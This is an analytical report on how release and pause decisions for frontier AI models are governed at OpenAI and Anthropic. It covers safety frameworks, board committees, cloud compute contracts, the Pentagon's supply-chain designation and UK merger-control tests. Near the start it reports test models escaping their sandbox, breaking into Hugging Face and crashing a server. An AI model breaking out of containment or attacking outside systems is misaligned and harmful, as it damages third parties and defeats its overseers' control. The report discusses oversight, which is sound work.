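| Halt | Leadership, or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The same two executives, or the board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one special case |
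| Change the safety policy | The company; the committee's role is not public | The board, on a proposal from the same two executives and in consultation with the Trust |

More junior people make some important decisions earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

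The report could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about these events at the time. A committee that reviews releases can't prevent an accident during testing unless someone tells it what is happening in the tests.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans to release the model.

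OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or adding stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, oversees these decisions. ETV Bharat reported at the time that the first version of the framework, from December 2023, allowed the board to reverse leadership's decisions.

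Leadership relies on employees to measure what a model can do. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has a team that assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's nonprofit needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose the October 2025 restructuring. They obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI, set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain, several of these commitments concern releases.

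When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose delaying a model for three months on safety grounds would cost shareholders $5 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss, whereas Anthropic's would have to weigh it against the public interest. Microsoft or Amazon therefore could not properly ask OpenAI's directors to release the model to protect its investment.

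OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety or security matter. Most delays also have a commercial side, and managers could describe a weak safeguard as a product quality problem, in which case the rule would offer less protection.

Under another commitment, the Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the nonprofit's board, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

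Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that nobody had pushed back. At other times, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and the wait delayed the model. This is the best public evidence that a body outside OpenAI's management has delayed a release. But the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes includes no dates or model names, so the requests may predate the 2025 commitments. Management agreed each time, so the requests also don't show what would happen if it refused.

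Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so managers probably keep much of the real authority over releases. The requests for data that Kolter described are one way to reduce that imbalance, because the model isn't released until the committee has an answer.

OpenAI also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026 it had not named one. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a large OpenAI customer.

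The report comes from people who campaign on these questions, and its evidence doesn't fully support some of its conclusions. For example, it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, mainly because of safety incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. But carelessness can cause an incident even if no director put profit first. The report's complaint about disclosure is stronger, and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

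### Astra and the rewriting of OpenAI's policy

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of Astra, an unreleased model and one of its most important products, while it strengthened its safeguards, as the framework requires. Internal tests had left the company unable to rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", which suggests that OpenAI did not need the government's permission to proceed.

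On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

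The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as Critical before updating the framework. Within the same few weeks, the company therefore both chose the standard for Astra and judged whether Astra met it. Not For Private Gain calls Astra's safeguards improvised. Even so, the framework did make OpenAI slow down a model it badly wanted to sell.

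The framework appears easier to change than OpenAI's corporate structure. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to alter its mission, sell major assets or amend its governance guidelines. Not For Private Gain's list of these actions does not include rewriting a safety policy, though the committee's right to approve safety actions might cover it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet.

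Stricter safety rules can also increase a developer's dependence on its cloud providers. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for its most capable models, which Constantin estimates takes about 20 per cent more computing. A training run that needed 100,000 chips before might now need about 120,000 to finish in the same time.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer. The officer is a member of staff who carries out the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and settles questions about what it means. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

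Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can go ahead with its plans. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. They tell the board and the Trust after they decide.

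Risk Reports do not coincide with releases, so Anthropic may sell a model for months before a full report covers it. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis at release.

The Trust has a direct veto in one situation. Suppose Anthropic's next model would help criminals break into computer systems, but a competitor already sells a model that helps them just as much. Anthropic might argue that its own release would add little danger, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

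In that case the Trust could refuse without going through the directors it elects. But someone must first decide that the argument played a major role. The responsible scaling officer interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose decision would need extra approval, so the officer may also decide whether that approval is needed.

According to Anthropic's record of changes, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the two executives have normally made their decision. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic into withdrawing a model, but it doesn't delay the release.

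The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto the changes, but it can normally elect a majority of the board's directors.

These procedures matter more because Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. Its early policies committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

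Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay a highly capable model when it can't make a strong case that the model is safe and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. In many other cases, management decides whether to pause. One example is the pause Amodei announced, which Eadicicco (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

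The responsible scaling officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If Amazon asked for a contractual right to launch every new model on a fixed date, for example, the officer should object before Anthropic signs. The policy also lets Anthropic remove material from a public Risk Report to meet contractual obligations to third parties, though it must disclose that it has removed something. A cloud contract could therefore limit what the public learns about a model's risks, even if it doesn't affect the decision to release the model.

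### Microsoft's joint safety board and the Bing test

Microsoft once had a formal role in reviewing OpenAI's models through the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, or before either company put it into another product. Microsoft has said this process covered several frontier models, including GPT-4.

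In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had bypassed OpenAI's board in 2022 by testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. The journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

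Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. According to Madhyamam, the confirmation was about which model Microsoft used. The New Yorker is the source of the claims that OpenAI advised against the tests and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

If the New Yorker is right, Microsoft decided on its own to release a model it had not developed. It had a licence, the machines and a search engine with millions of users, so it could launch the model without OpenAI. The joint board could review only what one of the companies brought to it. OpenAI could have complained or gone to court, but by then people in India would already have been using the model.

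The incident also shows that a joint review does little to protect a developer once its partner has a working copy of the model. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, so OpenAI could face the same problem with a far more capable model.

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Microsoft wrote its account of the board no later than 2023, while OpenAI was still working on its first safety policy. The two companies now compete in many products, and Microsoft may pursue AGI independently, so they may share less about unreleased models than they did in 2021. If the board has closed, each company has lost a formal chance to object to the other's releases.

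### Control of the shop, not of the model

A cloud company decides what it offers in its own marketplace. It can refuse a new model, release it later than the developer does, or add its own filter. If Google declined to sell a new version of Claude, Anthropic could still offer it directly and through Amazon and Microsoft.

Such a refusal can still be expensive. Suppose a developer makes 30 per cent of its sales through one marketplace, and the marketplace's owner refuses to list its next model. If half of those customers would buy it elsewhere, the developer loses 15 per cent of the model's expected sales. It might change a safeguard or a price to avoid that loss, or it might accept it. A refusal by every marketplace at once would hurt Anthropic badly, since marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue.

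| Action | Can the cloud company do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Keep a model out of its own marketplace | Usually, unless it has promised to list the model |
| Add a stricter filter for its own customers | Usually |
| Stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere | Only with an exclusivity or simultaneous-launch term |
| Release a model that the developer is holding back | Only if it has a copy, and lawfully only if its licence allows it |
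| Change the developer's safety tests | No |

Under a simultaneous-launch (parity) term, a delay in one marketplace can hold up the release everywhere.

Some of a model's caution comes from training, so it remains wherever the model runs, but other protections are separate programs. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI models that examine prompts and answers and can block dangerous ones. It exempts some trusted users because a security researcher, for example, may need answers that it would not give to everyone.

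When a model runs on a cloud company's machines, the developer and the cloud company must agree in the contract who operates the classifiers and who grants exemptions. If the cloud company does both, it could weaken a protection without changing the model. If the developer approves a release before settling these points, the release's safety will depend partly on choices someone else makes later.

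### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave the model to selected organisations, including cloud companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software.

These companies could use the model before the public and tell Anthropic what they found, but this early access did not itself give them a right to approve the release. They learned about the model's abilities months before most customers did, and may have had a chance to influence the safeguards for later models. Anthropic chose which companies received access and for what purpose. A cloud company that wanted to sell the model to its own customers still needed Anthropic's agreement.

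The episode is modest evidence that Anthropic can restrict a model even when Amazon and Google would earn money from selling it. But both companies had a reason to welcome the restriction. They run software that much of the economy depends on, and early access let them repair it before attackers could get a similar model. Restricting a model that was dangerous to the public but harmless to cloud companies would be stronger evidence.

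When OpenAI launched Astra, it sold the model to the public but limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A release decision can therefore include separate decisions about features and customers. A partner might accept the launch date but still argue about which of its customers get the restricted tools.

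### Whom the law holds responsible

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both place most duties for a frontier model on the company that developed it. The AI Act calls this company the model's "provider" and defines it as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. This is usually the AI developer, not the cloud company. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

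SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing. The largest must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A cloud company does not become the developer under either law just by renting out the machines or reselling the model.

| What the cloud company does with another company's model | AI Act duties | SB 53 duties |
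|---|---|---|
| Hosts it, or resells it under the developer's name | Developer | Developer |
| Builds it into a product of its own | Developer for the model, cloud company for the product | Developer |
| Trains it much further | Cloud company may become the provider of the new version | Developer, unless the cloud company's own training passes the threshold |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also train their own models and can have all the duties of a developer for those models. But if a licensee repeated the Bing test in California today with an unmodified model, SB 53's framework and reporting duties would fall on the company that trained the model.

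These laws therefore give a developer a legal reason to insist on certain terms in its hosting contracts, which could strengthen its position in negotiations. If criminals misuse a model through a cloud marketplace, the first signs may appear in the cloud company's records. The developer can report the incident promptly only if the host tells it, and can limit the damage only if the contract lets it restrict or withdraw the model.

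The legal duties are narrower than the companies' voluntary promises. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it risks penalties in California if it breaks this framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the document omits the *Preparedness Framework*'s commitment to stop further development of a model at the Critical level. The document also applies mostly to models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. OpenAI's strongest promise to stop is therefore in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now rewriting, and neither law requires a cloud provider to make OpenAI keep that promise.

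## Do compute commitments make it harder to delay or restrict a model?

A developer that has committed to buying computing power still has to pay for it if it delays a model. A six-week delay makes little difference to a company with as much cash as Anthropic, but a delay of a year or two could matter a lot, because Anthropic's bills will rise steeply and it needs growing sales to pay them.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

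Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum payments that it owes "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and now rents data centres to Anthropic under looser contracts. The table combines Zinner's account with later figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

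| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
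| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice by either side, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, less than a third of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the rest is in contracts that a party can still terminate, or that begin only if the supplier obtains financing, buildings or official approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site.

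Cloud providers earn revenue from compute commitments only as they deliver working capacity. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. If Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity on time, Anthropic may be able to cancel that block, but Anthropic still won't have the chips it wanted for training.

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of its future services, which is 4 per cent of what Anthropic owes the three clouds. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

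### OpenAI's larger commitments

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, more than Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon combined. A week later, it committed another $38 billion to AWS. OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic about the terms, and has not said how much of either sum it would owe if it used less, or when it could cancel.

Those details can change what a headline figure means. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* relayed a report in May 2026 that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years, or about $3.3 billion a month. The minimum in Anthropic's filing averages less than half that. Zinner cautions that the two figures may cover different agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. If OpenAI's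 $250 billion also mixes firm minimums with estimates, a pause would cost it less than the total suggests.

Despite its compute commitments, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards for Astra. The delay lasted weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could afford to stop for a year.

### What six weeks cost

Spread evenly, the Google minimum comes to about $1.38 billion a month for 88 months, and the Amazon minimum to about $0.92 billion a month for 120 months. Together they average $2.3 billion a month, or about $3.2 billion over six weeks. Microsoft's minimum would raise the six-week total to $3.9 billion.

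The $3.2 billion is not the cost of delaying a training run for six weeks, partly because Anthropic doesn't pay in equal instalments. Cape Fear Advisors puts one group of its long-term commitments at $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, so six weeks in 2028 would cost about 50% more than six weeks in 2027.

Anthropic owes the money for its committed compute whether or not it delays a training run, but during a delay it can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. In the third quarter of 2026, it also rented $5.0 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. If a delay frees chips that can do the same work, Anthropic can rent less of this capacity and recover part of the cost. Chips that suit one task may not suit another, so some would probably go unused.

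The larger cost of a delay is likely to be the sales lost while a better model is held back. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic brings in about $7.7 billion in revenue every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by a tenth, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue. Withdrawing every model from sale for six weeks would cost the full $7.7 billion.

A minimum payment also changes who bears the cost of idle machines. Suppose a developer uses $100 million of computing a week and stops for six weeks. If it pays only for what it uses, it saves $600 million and the provider loses that much in sales. If it owes the $100 million a week regardless, it saves nothing and the provider still receives the full amount. The commitment makes the pause more expensive for the developer but gives the provider less reason to object.

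A pause of a year or more would test Anthropic's finances. In the twelve months after September 2026, Anthropic has $69.8 billion in commitments due, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised more than $100 billion from share sales in November. Together, these funds could cover that year's commitments more than three times over.

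However, the remaining commitments total more than $800 billion, about a quarter of which is conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. A pause long enough to end its growth would eventually force it to renegotiate with its suppliers or start selling new models again.

### The delay of November 2026

A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November offers a limited test of these pressures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures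 could keep up with development.

Amodei said the training delay would give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others there, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

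Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amazon's stake was worth $161 billion at the offer price, and a 7 per cent rise on that amount is about $11 billion, far more than six weeks of minimum payments. But the delay may not have caused the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which some investors may have taken as a sign of its technical lead.

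How much the delay slows progress depends on what one measures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is half the lead. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The later training run may therefore start with better methods.

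Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. The same forecasters expect this rule to have a larger effect than the training delay if Anthropic keeps to it. They estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Anthropic can use its chips for other work during the wait, so its compute contracts don't make the rule harder to follow.

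Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't tell whether Archimedes is right without Anthropic's training schedule. If he or she is, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay is almost no evidence about its suppliers' influence.

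If the delay was genuine, a rich developer was able to postpone one training run despite owing $276.2 billion in minimum payments. A cloud supplier could still have objected in private. But the delay wasn't clearly against the suppliers' interests, because their minimum payments continued and Google, which sells its own Gemini models, may gain from a slower competitor. A long delay by a developer short of money, against its cloud provider's known wishes, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

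Anthropic's earlier restriction of Claude Mythos Preview lasted longer. Amodei said Anthropic held the model back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, yet its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. A developer with other models that customers want can hold one back and still pay its bills. This would be harder if its older models had fallen behind the competition.

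### What suppliers would lose

Suppliers also depend on their largest customers. Anthropic accounted for more than 40 per cent of Google's cloud backlog (orders not yet fulfilled), according to the Reuters story, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose about 2 per cent on the news. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 per cent of AWS's backlog, according to Sean. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's backlog in early 2026.

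Developers' valuations also affect the profits that cloud providers report. Between January and September 2026, Amazon booked gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, mainly because Anthropic's value rose, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

This dependence makes it costly for a cloud provider to carry out a threat against a developer, but it also gives Google and Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to keep growing. They might tolerate a six-week pause but oppose one that made investors doubt whether Anthropic could pay for its compute.

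The clouds also earn fees on sales through their marketplaces. These sales made up 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The fees that the clouds keep on them rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. If Anthropic withdrew a model for safety reasons, the clouds would still receive the minimum payments under their computing contracts but would lose marketplace fees, so the marketplaces, unlike the contracts, give them a reason to oppose a restriction.

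Amazon could also use these commercial ties to collect a debt. Zinner reports that Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If these agreements cover Claude's sales on AWS, Amazon could keep money from those sales until the debt was repaid. The sum is too small to put much pressure on Anthropic now, but losing that money would immediately hurt a developer short of cash.

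Anthropic has warned that cloud providers may put their own needs first. Its contracts offer some protection, because a provider that fails to deliver promised capacity may lose the minimum payments. The contracts protect Anthropic less when it needs more capacity than it has reserved, or when the provider runs short of money. Anthropic told investors that some suppliers rely on outside financing, and that without that financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A supplier that lacked financing could delay a training run without intending to influence it.

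### Could a supplier take the machines back?

The cancellation terms that Zinner and Sean describe cover breaches, undelivered capacity and notice periods. None lets a supplier suspend or reclaim capacity because of how a model behaves. Standard cloud contracts commonly allow a provider to suspend a customer whose activity threatens the provider's systems or breaks the law, and a provider might use such a clause if a customer's model were attacking other computers. That would be a kind of safety measure, but it would leave the provider to judge what the model was doing.

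Once the first periods of its contracts end, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice, so it won't need a clause about conduct to do so. Musk has attacked Claude in public, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts, but SpaceX has continued to rent capacity to Anthropic. In July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). This promise gives Anthropic less protection than a contract would, but SpaceX has a financial reason to keep it, because it earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

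SpaceX seems more likely to raise its price than to cut Anthropic off completely. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could end the contracts and offer new ones at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice but to accept. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, so the new price would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if computing power became cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

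Both are right about the clause, but its effect will depend on the market when notice becomes possible. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either company could exit the first contract by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Anthropic expects to make nearly all the payments under its conditional contracts after September 2027, so much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's will probably arrive after those exit dates. SpaceX's bargaining position could therefore be strongest in the spring and summer of 2027.

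However, a short notice period helps a developer that wants to pause. Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within about three months of giving notice, whereas it owes Google minimum payments until 2033. The SpaceX contract is the cheapest to leave during a long pause, although it gives Anthropic the least security of supply.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can pressure a developer through the companies that use its models or supply its computing power. In 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) pressured Anthropic through companies that use its models after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on Claude.

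In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

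The designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military, so the restriction affected what they could offer an important customer. It did not stop them from selling Claude to anyone else or renting machines to Anthropic.

The cloud companies kept expanding their business with Anthropic. Google signed its hosting agreement in March and Amazon signed its own in April, and both bought more Anthropic shares under agreements from those months. In May, Anthropic said that Claude was available on all three major clouds. Microsoft bought shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing in November. If any of the three privately pressed Anthropic to give in to the Pentagon, it did not make its business conditional on Anthropic agreeing.

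Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by that law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

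Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that refuses to relax its restrictions can lose military customers, including those it reaches through contractors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling because it widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what they may use. A cautious contractor might drop Claude from all its work rather than keep its military projects separate.

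A government that barred its contractors from supplying Anthropic with computing power would have far more leverage. Amazon would then have to choose between its Pentagon contracts and minimum payments from Anthropic that average $11 billion a year. If Amazon and the other cloud providers kept their Pentagon contracts, Anthropic could lose most of the machines it uses to train and serve Claude, and its founders' votes and its Trust would not help it replace them.

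## How do UK and European merger authorities test whether control has moved?

Competition authorities can review a merger only if one company has gained control, or at least some influence, over another. They have therefore had to decide whether cloud providers control AI developers, and they can make companies hand over contracts and internal messages. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the fullest findings. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it ruled on five deals between large technology companies and AI developers and blocked none.

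### Three levels of control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company's "policy", meaning how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

| Level | What the investor can do | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Influence policy materially | Enough votes to block major resolutions, a board seat, or a developer that depends on the investor's money or supplies |
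| De facto control | Determine policy in practice, without a majority of the votes | A majority of the votes that shareholders actually cast, or dependence so strong that the company cannot refuse |
| Legal control | Outvote all other shareholders | More than half of the votes |

A holding of 25 per cent or more generally counts as material influence, according to the law firm Willkie's briefing *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). The figure comes from company law. A UK company needs 75 per cent of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, for example to change its constitution, so anyone with more than 25 per cent can block one.

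A smaller stake can be enough if other shareholders don't vote. Suppose an investor holds 20 per cent of the votes, and shareholders with 70 per cent, including the investor, usually vote. The investor then casts 28.6 per cent of the votes and can block a special resolution. With a 40 per cent stake and the same turnout, it would cast 57 per cent and could pass ordinary resolutions alone, which would be strong evidence of de facto control. The authority therefore looks at attendance and voting records as well as the list of shareholders.

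*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA's decision on Google's investment, lists board seats, supply contracts and expertise, as well as votes, as possible sources of influence. An investor's expertise may lead others to follow its advice. A lender may have influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company adopts a particular policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects the investor to object. This influence is hard to prove, since the investor may never have voiced an objection.

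A company can have material influence over another without owning shares in it. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial contract can create this influence, for instance by making the other company economically dependent.

### Why only a step up counts

The CMA can review a deal when an investor first gains material influence, and again if the investor moves up to de facto or legal control. It can't review an increase in influence that stays within the same level. Material influence covers a wide range, from an investor that management must listen to up to one that nearly always gets its way.

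The deal must also be large enough and recent enough. In the 2024 cases, the developer needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts became public, whichever is later.

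Microsoft's investments in OpenAI show how a partnership can grow without triggering a review. In 2019 the CMA's merger staff saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023, Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI, which came with a $10 billion investment. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and the new agreement did not change this. By then it was too late to review the 2019 deal.

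If an authority could reopen a case whenever an investor gained a little more influence, companies would never be sure their contracts were safe. But the existing rule favours investors that enter early. They gain influence while the developer is too small to attract attention, and can then build on it for years before they reach the next level.

### How the CMA judged Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. This led the CMA to suspect that Microsoft's level of control over OpenAI had increased, and on 8 December it began asking whether Microsoft now had de facto control.

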